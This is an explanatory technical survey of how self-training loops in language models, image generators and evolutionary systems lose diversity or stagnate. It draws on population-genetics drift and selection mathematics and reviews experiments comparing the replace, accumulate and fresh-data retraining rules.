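# Collapse and Stagnation in Systems That Learn from Their Own Output

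## How a learning system can lose variety or stop improving

Many systems learn in cycles, using their output from one round as material for the next. A language model may train on text that an earlier model wrote, or on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. An evolutionary algorithm searches for good designs by copying and altering the better ones it has found so far, building each generation from the last. These cycles can improve performance greatly, but they can also make the output less varied or worse, or continue without further gain. The best-known failure is model collapse, in which generative models trained on earlier models' output lose the rare parts of the original data first. Related failures occur in systems very different from language models, and population geneticists worked out much of the underlying mathematics in the early 1930s.

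### The loop and its vocabulary

In each cycle, the system produces output, something selects part of it or lets all of it through, and the system learns from what remains before producing again. Selection here means any step that makes some outputs more likely than others to be copied or learned from, such as an editor rejecting drafts or a test suite discarding faulty programs.

In machine learning, the system is usually a model, a large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it does this. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model's output comes closer to a set of examples. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set, usually to fit it to a particular kind of task. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and training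 makes the high-scoring outputs more probable.

A language model produces text by sampling. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), then picks one at random according to those probabilities (Druck and Smith, 2026, *RAG Collapse*). The same question can therefore get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 1, the model uses its probabilities unchanged. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

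### Four outcomes

Suppose a model writes riddles and does arithmetic, and retrains every week on its own output. After a year, it might lose diversity and answer every request for a riddle with the same one, perhaps a good one. It might lose quality, so that its riddles are as varied as ever but no longer have solutions. Or it might stagnate, with riddles no better in week fifty than in week ten despite continued training. The same model might also have gone from giving five different answers to 17 × 23 to always giving 391, which is healthy convergence. Counting distinct answers doesn't distinguish this convergence from the repeated riddle, because the count drops to one in both cases.

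Whether sameness is a fault thus depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight kinds on this basis. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. The answer to how many divisors 196 has should always be the same, though the method of finding it may usefully vary. Druck and Smith leave purely factual questions out of their experiments because the answers are already "collapsed (correctly)".

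Confusion between the outcomes has led researchers to disagree about whether a model has collapsed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. In one dispute they describe, an image generator trained partly on its own pictures had doubled its error by the fifth round, after which the error levelled off. The team that ran the experiment counted any rise in error as collapse, so they concluded that the model had collapsed. A second team reserved the word for error that grows without limit, and took the same graph as evidence that the model had not collapsed. Both teams agreed that quality fell and then held steady.

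### Measuring variety

The usual measure of spread for numerical outputs is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a loop that repeatedly fits a bell curve to a sample and draws the next sample from the fitted curve. The variance tends towards zero, while the expected error grows without bound because the mean wanders at random away from its true value. The loss of variety and the growing error have largely separate causes, so fixing one may not fix the other.

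Most of the outputs that matter here are kinds of thing: words, answers, strategies, designs. Let p stand for the share of each kind. Shannon entropy is −Σ p ln p, the sum running over all kinds. It is zero when one kind has everything and highest when all kinds are equally common. The exponential of the entropy is easier to read. It gives the effective number of kinds, meaning how many equally common kinds would have the same spread. A further measure is H = 1 − Σp², the chance that two random draws differ in kind. Geneticists call it heterozygosity, and Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, use the same formula for customs and skills that people learn from each other. Four kinds of answer in different proportions give these values:

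| Shares of the four kinds | Kinds present | Entropy | Effective number | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 4 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 0.48 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 4 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

A plain count doesn't reflect the change at all. But entropy and H are not very sensitive to the tail, the rare cases in a distribution. If a distribution has nine kinds with 11% each and ten rare kinds with 0.1% each, losing all ten rare kinds cuts the count from 19 to 9, but lowers the effective number only from 9.5 to 9.0 and H from 0.891 to 0.889. Because the tail disappears in the first stage of model collapse, someone who tracks only H could miss that stage.

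All these measures also depend on which outputs are counted as the same kind. Two riddles, for example, may share no words but have the same plot. In a small study of 105 pairs of answers, Jain and colleagues compared several automatic measures with people's judgement of whether two answers differed in a way that mattered. Differences in vocabulary matched that judgement only moderately, with a rank correlation between 0.6 and 0.7. Language models told what counts as a difference for each kind of task reached 0.90 or more.

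Average quality is no substitute for any of this, because it can rise while the rare cases vanish. Suppose 95% of the questions a model receives are common and 5% are rare. It gets 80% of the common questions right and 60% of the rare ones, an average of 79%. After retraining, it gets 90% of the common questions right and none of the rare ones, which raises the average to 85.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish the expected error over all real data from the expected error on improbable data alone, and note that the first can stay stable while the second gets worse.

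*DIVE* (2025) reports a similar effect in practice. When models repeatedly retrained on their own attempts at mathematics problems, their performance improved from round to round while the diversity of their solutions consistently declined. A modified procedure that selected for variety as well as quality reached comparable accuracy without the decline, so the models could improve without losing diversity. However, a fall in diversity may reflect legitimate specialisation, and *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) advises checking quality independently before using a diversity score to filter data or models.

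### Drift

Drift is a change in frequencies caused only by chance in sampling. Druck and Smith illustrate it with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a one in six chance that no 2 comes up. If you then reweight the die to match those ten rolls, its chance of showing a 2 becomes zero, and further rolls can't bring the 2 back.

A single draw has probability 1 − p of missing a type whose share is p, so N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For a type with a 1% share and 100 draws, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A larger sample is less likely to miss that type, but it can still miss rarer ones. A thousand draws would miss the 1% type only about four times in 100,000, but would miss a type with a 0.1% share about 37% of the time.

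This process has no bias against rare types. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026), a mathematical study of public text that models both write and learn from, shows that a rare word's expected share stays exactly the same from one round to the next. In the example above, the 1% type disappears in 37% of cases and averages a share of about 1.6% in the other 63%, so the overall average is still 1%. The next round can reverse a gain, but it cannot bring back a type that has disappeared.

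Repeating the draw over many rounds gives the Wright–Fisher model, the standard account of drift in population genetics. In the genetics textbook chapter *Genetic Drift*, Pritchard (2023) pictures a bag that holds every copy of a gene in the population. Each copy in the next generation comes from drawing one copy from the bag, noting its variant, and putting it back.

How fast does variety disappear? Let a new model simply reproduce the frequencies found in N samples of its predecessor's output, and draw twice from the new model. With probability 1/N both draws land on the same sample, and then they cannot differ. Otherwise they land on two separate samples, and these differ with the old probability H. Therefore

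expected H after one round = (1 − 1/N) × H.

With N = 100, each round removes on average 1% of the remaining variety, so H halves in about 69 rounds (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). With N = 1,000, halving takes 693 rounds. The derivation follows Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, who write 2N instead of N because each individual in their model carries two copies of a gene. They calculate that halving would take 1.38 million generations, or about 28 million years, in a human population of one million. According to *Understanding crop genetic diversity under modern plant breeding*, experiments with fruit flies have confirmed the formula.

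Deffner and colleagues stress that sample size affects the speed of drift but not its final outcome. If no new variety comes in, one type eventually replaces all the others, and each type's chance of doing so equals its initial share. A brief drop in population size can also affect drift more than a long period at a large size. In one of their examples, a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to ten people ten generations earlier has an effective size of only about 92. By the same reasoning, a loop that trains on a very small sample even once will have less variety long afterwards.

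Before modern language models, Crutchfield and Whalen (2012) extended the idea of genetic drift to learners. *Structural Drift* studied chains in which each learner builds a model from its teacher's samples, then generates samples for its own student. It compared the simplest case to flipping a biased coin, estimating the bias from the results, and flipping a new coin with that estimated bias, until the coin always lands the same way up. Real neural networks copy less exactly. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, ran several through such a loop. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and lost variety more slowly than the Wright–Fisher formula predicts. An image generator favoured its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted. The Wright–Fisher rate is therefore best used as a baseline for comparison.

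### Selection

Selection shifts shares toward the types that leave more copies. If a type leaves 10% more copies per round than its rivals, its ratio to them grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. If it starts at half the population, a ratio of 1 to 1, the ratio after ten rounds is 2.6 to 1 and the type's share is 72%. After 24 rounds the share is 91%, and after 48 the ratio is 97 to 1, a share of about 99%.

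That calculation doesn't depend on the number of draws. A sample a hundred times larger slows drift a hundredfold but doesn't slow selection, so more data only helps with the variety lost to drift.

While a type is still rare, though, chance affects its survival more than its advantage does. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* gives the rule that combines selection and chance. If k of N individuals belong to a type with advantage s, each draw for the next round picks that type with probability (1 + s)k / ((1 + s)k + N − k). For a single copy among 100 with a 10% advantage, this probability is 1.1%, and all 100 draws miss the type 33% of the time, compared with 37% if it had no advantage. A useful new type can therefore easily vanish before selection has time to spread it.

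Selection can happen without a judge of quality. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, each a single token, and each successor learns exactly the distribution produced by sampling its predecessor at temperature 0.5. This squares the odds of A against B each round, so A's share rises from 60% to 69%, 84%, 96% and then 99.8% over four rounds. A's share grows because A was more common at the start, whether or not it is correct.

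When the selector does favour quality, the system can improve only up to a limit. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses an idealised loop that retrains on curated samples, with a reward representing the curators' preferences. Reward rises and diversity falls as the loop converges on the highest-reward outputs that the initial model could already produce, after which improvement stops. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, and all others disappear. This would be fine for a sum with one right answer, but a system that writes riddles would end up repeating a fixed set.

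Selection generally halts in this way because it acts on differences and uses them up. In the 48-round example, the favoured type gained 2.4 percentage points in the first round but would gain less than a tenth of a point in the forty-ninth. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues point out that selection cannot change the average of a uniform population and creates no new variation. This is the main link between a loss of diversity and stagnation. A system may also stop improving because it has reached the best available answer or can no longer learn from the variety it has.

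A system can settle into a stable state without losing structure. Riis compares two rules for publishing text written by simple models that predict each word from the few before it. When the models published everything they generated, the shared text lost all patterns longer than the models' short window. When publication depended on a quality standard that required longer patterns, the text also settled into a stable state but kept those patterns.

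### Where new variety comes from

In biology, new variety comes from mutation, and even a low mutation rate can maintain a lot of it. Pritchard derives the level of H at which mutation adds variants as fast as drift removes them. For a pool of 100 draws in which one draw in a hundred turns into a type never seen before, the formula gives an H of about two thirds. Without mutation, H would fall to zero. A learning system may get new variety from random changes, a deliberately exploratory search, or fresh data such as new human writing.

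Some variety may also remain in the model but go unused. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a survey of 105 language models, found that their most common answer was about twice as dominant as the most common answer among people. The models have the rarer words in their weights but seldom produce them, and when asked for something unusual, they tend to give the most common of the unusual answers. This concentration of output on a few kinds of answer is called mode collapse. Unlike the 2 that the die has lost, a type that still has a small probability can come back if sampling or training changes. But once the model is retrained only on its own output, even these rarely produced types are exposed to drift.

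Three questions therefore apply to any system of this kind. The first is whether the loop feeds back all or part of its output, how large the sample is, and whether it is added to the earlier data or replaces them. The second is what does the selecting, and whether it favours correct answers, popular ones, or those that were already common. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), exact self-imitation has no direction of improvement, so any gain must come from corrective information that enters the loop through selection. The third is where new variety comes from, and whether it arrives faster than drift and selection remove it.

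## Models trained only on the previous model's output

The simplest loop trains each new model on everything the previous model produced, discards all earlier data and adds no data from elsewhere. Researchers call this retraining rule *replace*. Two groups studied it at about the same time in 2023. One worked largely on text and called the result model collapse. The other worked on images and called it Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease, which spread among cattle through feed made from other cattle.

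### From church towers to jackrabbits

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's language model with 125 million weights, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and had it continue the same original blocks to produce data for its successor, so human text still served as prompts even when none of it remained in the training data. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds (the starting numbers for a computer's random choices).

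Shumailov and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among when it predicts real text, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on wikitext2 before fine-tuning and 34 afterwards. When no original data was kept, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations, which would put it between 54 and 62. In a second version, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles. The damage was minor, and they plot it on a scale that ends at 42. The two versions aren't perfectly comparable, because the models in the second also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

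One prompt was about the masons who built medieval parish church towers. The first model produced a fluent passage on Perpendicular Revival architecture, but it dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The next model's text was about St Peter's Basilica, which it placed in Rome or Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation the output was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

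Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early model collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late model collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. They also used the first model to score its successors' text. Later generations produced more text that the first model rated as highly probable, but also some that it would almost never have produced. The loop was narrowing the output while adding new errors, and the blue-tailed jackrabbits look like one of those errors.

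They trace collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations:

- Statistical approximation error comes from learning from a finite sample, and would vanish with an infinite one. They regard it as the primary cause.
- Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps.
- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data.

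### The effect of the search method

OPT-125m is a very small model, and the way Shumailov and colleagues generated text may matter even more. They used five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the most probable complete one. Beam search therefore selects for likely text before any retraining. It also tends to repeat phrases. To test whether repetition was the cause, they added a strong penalty for it. The penalty pushed the models into less probable continuations, and perplexity rose to about double the original. Repetition is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but beam search may still be.

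Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested the search method directly by varying how models chose their words in a similar loop. They used the same Wikipedia data and two other small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. The table gives perplexity for the model trained on human text and for the ninth generation after it.

| Method of choosing words | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
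|---|---|---|
| Five-way beam search | 29.3 → 78.1 | 13.4 → 88.9 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 29.2 → 44.6 | 13.4 → 23.7 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 29.3 → 58.6 | 13.4 → 14.8 |

Nearly all the damage beam search did to SmolLM2 disappeared when the model sampled from its own probabilities instead. Drayson and colleagues dropped beam search from their later experiments because the collapse it caused was unrealistic.

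GPT-2 deteriorated even under plain sampling. Its text became more varied than human writing, with a diversity score of 99.8 against 88.8, while a measure of resemblance to human text fell from 90 to 7. The diversity score alone would not have revealed this failure. At temperature 0.9, the diversity score instead fell from 88 to 25 for GPT-2 and from 83 to 24 for SmolLM2. The small reduction in temperature compounds, so nine rounds of exact copying at 0.9 would sharpen the probabilities as much as one round at 0.9^9, or about 0.39.

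### Why exact copying ends in a single value

Beam search and low temperature speed up the loss of variety, but a loop without either would still lose it. If each new model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, sampling is the only source of error. Shumailov and colleagues treat this loop as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The state is each type's share of the M samples.

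If all M samples are of one type, the next model can produce only that type, so the chain can never leave this "absorbing" state. From any other state, the next M draws could all land on the same type. At least one type always has a share of 1/M or more, so the chance of this is at least (1/M)^M at every step. That bound is tiny, but because it is fixed, the loop is certain to end with a single type eventually.

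A type with probability q has a (1 − q)^M chance of being lost in a single round of M draws, as in drift. The published article gives 1 − q instead, but that is the chance that the type is eventually lost, since a type's chance of becoming the sole survivor equals its initial share. A type with a 1% share has a 37% chance of disappearing in a first round of 100 draws and a 99% chance of disappearing eventually.

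The article's mathematics assumes that every dataset comes entirely from the newest model, but the printed condition mistakenly set that model's contribution to zero. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the wrong symbol and changed nothing else.

Collapse is certain in the long run, but how long each word lasts varies. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that this time is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A word that occurred λ times survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). A word that occurred 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds. A word that occurred once has about a 2% chance of doing so, according to their more exact formula.

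### Refitting a bell curve

The same thing happens, by a less obvious route, in the loop that repeatedly refits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to its own samples. With n samples a round, Suresh and colleagues describe the variance by the rule

new variance = old variance × F,

where F is a random factor, a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom divided by n − 1. Its average is exactly 1, because the usual estimate of variance is right on average. The expected variance therefore never changes, and yet the variance in any single run goes to zero.

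The explanation is that the factors multiply. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the starting value, although the two changes average out to nothing. To find the typical rate, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. When F is close to 1, ln F is approximately (F − 1) − (F − 1)²/2. The first term averages zero. The average of (F − 1)² is the variance of F, which is 2/(n − 1), so ln F averages about −1/(n − 1). A typical run's variance thus shrinks each round by a factor of about

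exp(−1/(n − 1)).

With n = 101, the variance in a typical run is multiplied by exp(−0.01) each round, a loss of about 1%, so it halves in about 69 rounds. Genetic drift removes heterozygosity at the same rate when there are 100 draws per generation. After 693 rounds, a typical run has about a thousandth of its original variance. The average variance over many runs is unchanged, because in a few runs the variance has become extremely large.

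The mean takes random steps whose size depends on the current variance. Its expected squared distance from the starting point grows by 1/n of the original variance each round, so with n = 101 it equals the original variance after 101 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected error therefore grows without limit. In any single run, however, Suresh and colleagues show that the steps shrink toward zero along with the variance and the mean settles, usually at the wrong value.

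Researchers have concluded that collapse from sampling alone could be very slow in practice, because real training sets are so large. If a bell curve were refitted each round to 70,000 samples from the previous curve, its variance would take about 48,500 rounds to halve. But image generators trained on that many pictures deteriorated visibly within five rounds.

### Picking the best-looking images

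In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of image models from scratch, whereas the OPT-125m study had fine-tuned a model already trained on English text. One series used StyleGAN2, which generates realistic pictures, and started with 70,000 photographs of faces. The other used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image step by step, and started with 60,000 handwritten digits. In both series, each synthetic round used as many images as the original real dataset.

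The researchers measured quality by precision and diversity by recall. Precision is the share of generated images that are close enough to real ones to count as realistic. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of what the generator produces. A generator that always makes the same realistic face has high precision and almost no recall.

When each generation trained on an unselected sample of its predecessor's images, both measures fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern appeared on the faces and grew stronger with every generation. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that it came from the generator's design, in which case a larger sample would not have removed it. The digits drifted away from real handwriting, and the clusters for the ten numerals merged. By the tenth generation, the digits were unreadable.

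People who publish or reuse generated images usually pick the best-looking ones or use a setting that keeps the generator close to its most typical output. Alemohammad and colleagues call this sampling bias and measure it by λ, which is 1 for unbiased sampling and 0 when the generator produces only its most typical images. With λ at 0.7 for the faces and 0.5 for the digits, precision rose and recall fell faster than with unbiased sampling. In a run with λ at 0.8, the digits stayed legible for 20 generations, but they became less varied, approaching a single version of each numeral, and recall fell to zero.

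The bell curve shows why biased sampling can preserve quality while reducing diversity. Each round draws from a curve whose variance has been multiplied by λ, so the expected variance falls by the same factor. At λ = 0.7, it is down to 17% of its original value after five rounds, regardless of sample size. The shrinking variance also limits how far the mean drifts, which keeps the output near the centre of the real data. At the same λ and with n = 101, the mean typically ends up only about 15% of the original standard deviation from its starting point, however many rounds are run.

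Critics of such experiments object that developers keep their real data. Alemohammad and colleagues therefore compared this fully synthetic loop with two others. In the synthetic augmentation loop, every generation also trained on the original real dataset. For the faces, the training set was all 70,000 photographs plus a pool of synthetic images that grew by 70,000 each round. Quality and diversity still declined, but more slowly. In the fresh data loop, each generation received real samples that no earlier model had seen. The error then settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on the sampling bias λ, and a poor first model had no lasting effect. In their bell-curve simulations, a moderate amount of synthetic data even helped, because it carried over information from real samples that earlier models had seen. With stronger sampling bias, less synthetic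 data could be added before it did harm.

### Wording, sentence structure and meaning

A text can vary in several ways, but recall measures diversity as a single quantity. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) measured three kinds of diversity separately in a series of six models based on OPT-350M, a larger relative of the model in the jackrabbit experiment. The first model trained on human text, and each of the others trained on its predecessor's output. Lexical diversity here is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. Syntactic diversity is the average difference between the grammatical structures of sentences. Semantic diversity is the average difference between their meanings, as estimated by another language model. The percentages below are for human text, the first model and the sixth.

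| Task | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

The range of meanings hardly narrowed. The stories were still about different things, but their sentences became more alike and the connections between those sentences less coherent. Abstracts in computational linguistics often end with a link to the paper's code, and by the fifth model a single generated abstract could contain a string of invented links.

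The table in Guo and colleagues' paper only partly supports their conclusion that diversity declines most in the most creative task. In stories, most of the loss of lexical diversity occurred in the first model, before any model had trained on synthetic text. From the first model to the sixth, lexical diversity fell by 13% in stories, 28% in news summaries and 39% in abstracts. The team also used a different sampling temperature for each task, from 0.3 for news to 0.7 for stories, so the effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of the temperature.

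Guo and colleagues then tried a filter that discarded the 20% of synthetic stories that looked least like acceptable English. Diversity fell faster, as it had when the image generators favoured typical pictures. They think this is because quality filters tend to keep common, less inventive writing.

### Reused random numbers

Some of the fastest collapses may result simply from reusing the same random seed in every generation. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own continuations in each of three generations. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in a run that kept the same seed, but ended at 0.95 in an otherwise identical run that changed the seed each generation.

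The text in these runs came from vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM divides each candidate's probability by a separate random number and takes the candidate with the highest result. If a user sets one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same position. A token that gets a very small random number at the fifth position will then turn up there in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on those texts makes such tokens more probable. If the next model generates text with the same seed, the same tokens get the same small numbers and beat the other candidates by a larger margin. In four of the runs with a repeated seed, a single phrase ended up in at least 99% of the samples.

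The effect occurs only when all prompts in a batch share a seed and the next generation uses the same seed again. Under these conditions, seven models lost most of their lexical diversity within three generations, keeping between 0.045 and 0.38 of the original level. When each prompt had its own seed, all seven kept at least 0.98. Liu and Han also examined the published data from a peer-reviewed study of model collapse that had used a shared seed, and found about as much repetition as they would expect a shared seed to cause.

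Reusing a seed across prompts doesn't explain the jackrabbits, since beam search makes no random choices. Giving each prompt its own seed doesn't make the loop safe either. When Liu and Han did this with eight models, five drifted slowly, as the theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations while their diversity scores stayed high, much as GPT-2 had done under plain sampling.

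### From new images to copies

Image generators also lose variety faster than the bell-curve mathematics predicts, and Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, argue that variance is the wrong thing to measure. They retrained diffusion models from scratch on their own output, starting from between 1,024 and 32,768 small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. In each round they measured the average distance from a generated image to the nearest image in the training set. A large distance means that the model generalises, producing new images, while a distance near zero means that it is copying training images it has memorised.

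The distance fell almost exponentially from round to round. Models that began with the largest set produced new images at first, but after several rounds they could only copy. Those that began with 1,024 photographs copied from the start. Diffusion models were already known to memorise small training sets and generalise from large ones, but here the set stayed the same size while its images grew more alike. They gathered into many tight clusters, but the overall spread of the clusters stayed about the same, so variance, which reflects that spread, barely changed.

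Shi and colleagues therefore estimated the entropy of each training set from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour. Entropy fell sharply over the rounds, and its correlation with the logarithm of the novelty measure was 0.91. The correlation with variance was much weaker. Some agreement between entropy and novelty is to be expected, since both are calculated from nearest-neighbour distances, and the team does not rigorously explain why entropy falls.

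A practical test gives the idea more support. Researchers assembled training sets by repeatedly adding the available image farthest from those already chosen. In one comparison, where the models drew on a pool of real and synthetic images from all earlier rounds, this cut the Fréchet inception distance (a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones) from 75.7 to 44.7 at the eighth round. The method also selected a high share of real photographs, which tend to lie outside the synthetic clusters. In a similar test on faces, 65% of the images it chose in the eighth round were real, compared with 12.5% under random choice, so much of the benefit may have come from the real images.

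## Retraining when human data stay in the mix

Developers rarely throw away their training data, and human writing stays on the web when a company releases a new model. The loops that ended in copied images and text about jackrabbits discarded all earlier data after each round, so they are a poor guide to ordinary practice. A more realistic rule is *accumulate*, which keeps all earlier data and adds each model's output to the pool. Error then usually levels off, but it may stay well above the level that human data alone would give, and rare cases can still disappear.

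### Replace against accumulate

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two rules on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. They trained language models with 9, 12, 42 and 125 million weights from scratch. Each model then generated a new dataset as large as the original. The next model trained either on those stories alone or on those stories plus all the earlier data.

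The error on held-out original stories rose from round to round at every model size when newly generated stories replaced the earlier training data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. With replacement, the error rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. By the eighth round of replacement, a model with 125 million weights was producing nonsense such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". After three rounds of accumulation, a model of the same size still produced a coherent story about a crab and its shell.

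Accumulation also gives later models more training data, which alone might explain the difference. The researchers therefore ran a version of the replace condition in which the purely synthetic dataset grew just as fast. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so both the original stories and the quantity of data mattered. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that served as real data, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data but doesn't test whether human writing has any particular value.

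A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules also kept a roughly constant error over eight rounds of accumulation. Accumulation worked less well for images. The team trained variational autoencoders, which compress pictures into short codes and learn to turn the codes back into pictures, on photographs of faces. Under replace, the generated faces converged on a single face. Under accumulate, the error still rose slowly. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but rarer details such as glasses and accessories disappeared, even though the original photographs were still in the training pool.

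### Why the error levels off

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, building on earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. Each data point has d input numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance σ². A model estimates the weights from T points. Its expected squared error is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

The model makes the next dataset by predicting outputs for the same inputs and adding new noise. If each new dataset replaces the previous one, the next estimate is the previous estimate plus a new, independent error. The variances of independent errors add up, so the expected error after n rounds is n × E, where E is the expected error after one round.

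Under accumulate, the estimate from the whole pool is the average of the estimates that each batch would give alone, because every batch has the same inputs. At round i, the earlier batches average out to the previous estimate, and the new batch gives the previous estimate plus a new error. Averaging over all i batches gives

new estimate = previous estimate + (new error)/i.

Dividing an error by i divides its variance by i². The total error after n rounds is E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64E. If the model instead trains only on its predecessor's output, but on i times as much of it at round i, the variance of the new error falls only by a factor of i. The total is then E × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows very slowly but has no upper limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of E.

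| Round | Replace | Replace, with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

A similar calculation applies to variety. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in a pool that grows by N samples a round. At round k, drift removes on average 1/(Nk²) of H, compared with 1/N under replace. With N = 100, H settles at about 98.4% of its value in the source, whereas under replace it halves every 69 rounds. No type in the original sample can vanish from the pool, because no samples are deleted. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves the same limit for the average variance of a repeatedly refitted bell curve. With n samples a round, this variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of the original, which is 98.4% for n = 100 and 84% for n = 10.

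The autoencoders lost the glasses because they didn't copy their data exactly. The regression model has the right form for its data, so its only errors come from sampling, and accumulation is very effective against those.

### A fixed training budget

Under full accumulation, the hundredth model must train on a hundred times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise, in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. They tried it on bell curves, linear regression, a method of smoothing data points into a curve, fine-tuning language models, and training small language models on TinyStories. In all five settings, the error was higher than under full accumulation and lower than when new data replaced the old. It typically rose slowly and then leveled off.

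They also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on varying numbers of real and synthetic examples. Adding about 1,024 synthetic examples reduced the error on real data when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer. When there were more, synthetic data nearly always increased it. Some datasets containing only real examples gave better results than mixtures with ten times as many real examples. Both the number of real examples and their share of the total therefore matter, and removing synthetic data sometimes helps more than collecting more real data.

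### The effect of fresh data

None of the loops so far in this section receive new human data after the first round. Suppose instead that a share m of each round's N training examples comes fresh from the original source. The rest comes from the previous model, and all earlier data are discarded. How much variety survives if each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data?

As in the calculation for drift without fresh data, two outputs of the new model can differ only if they trace back to separate training examples, which has probability 1 − 1/N. With probability (1 − m)², both of these examples came from the previous model, and they differ with that model's probability H. If at least one is fresh, they differ on average with the source's probability, H₀. A single fresh example is enough for this because drift has no bias. The previous model's frequencies equal the source's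 on average, so comparing its output with a fresh example is on average like comparing two fresh examples. H therefore settles at the value H* that satisfies

H* = (1 − 1/N)[(1 − m)²H* + (1 − (1 − m)²)H₀].

With N = 100, 10% fresh data keeps about 95% of the original H, and 1% keeps about 66%. The number of fresh examples matters much more than their share. Ten per round keep about 95% of H whether the round has 100 examples or 1,000, and one per round keeps about two thirds in either case. A training set with a billion examples would therefore need only a tiny share of fresh data to hold off drift.

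Preserving rare types of example takes more fresh human data. If each round adds only ten fresh examples, a type that makes up 0.1% of human data will appear among them about once in a hundred rounds, and it may soon vanish again.

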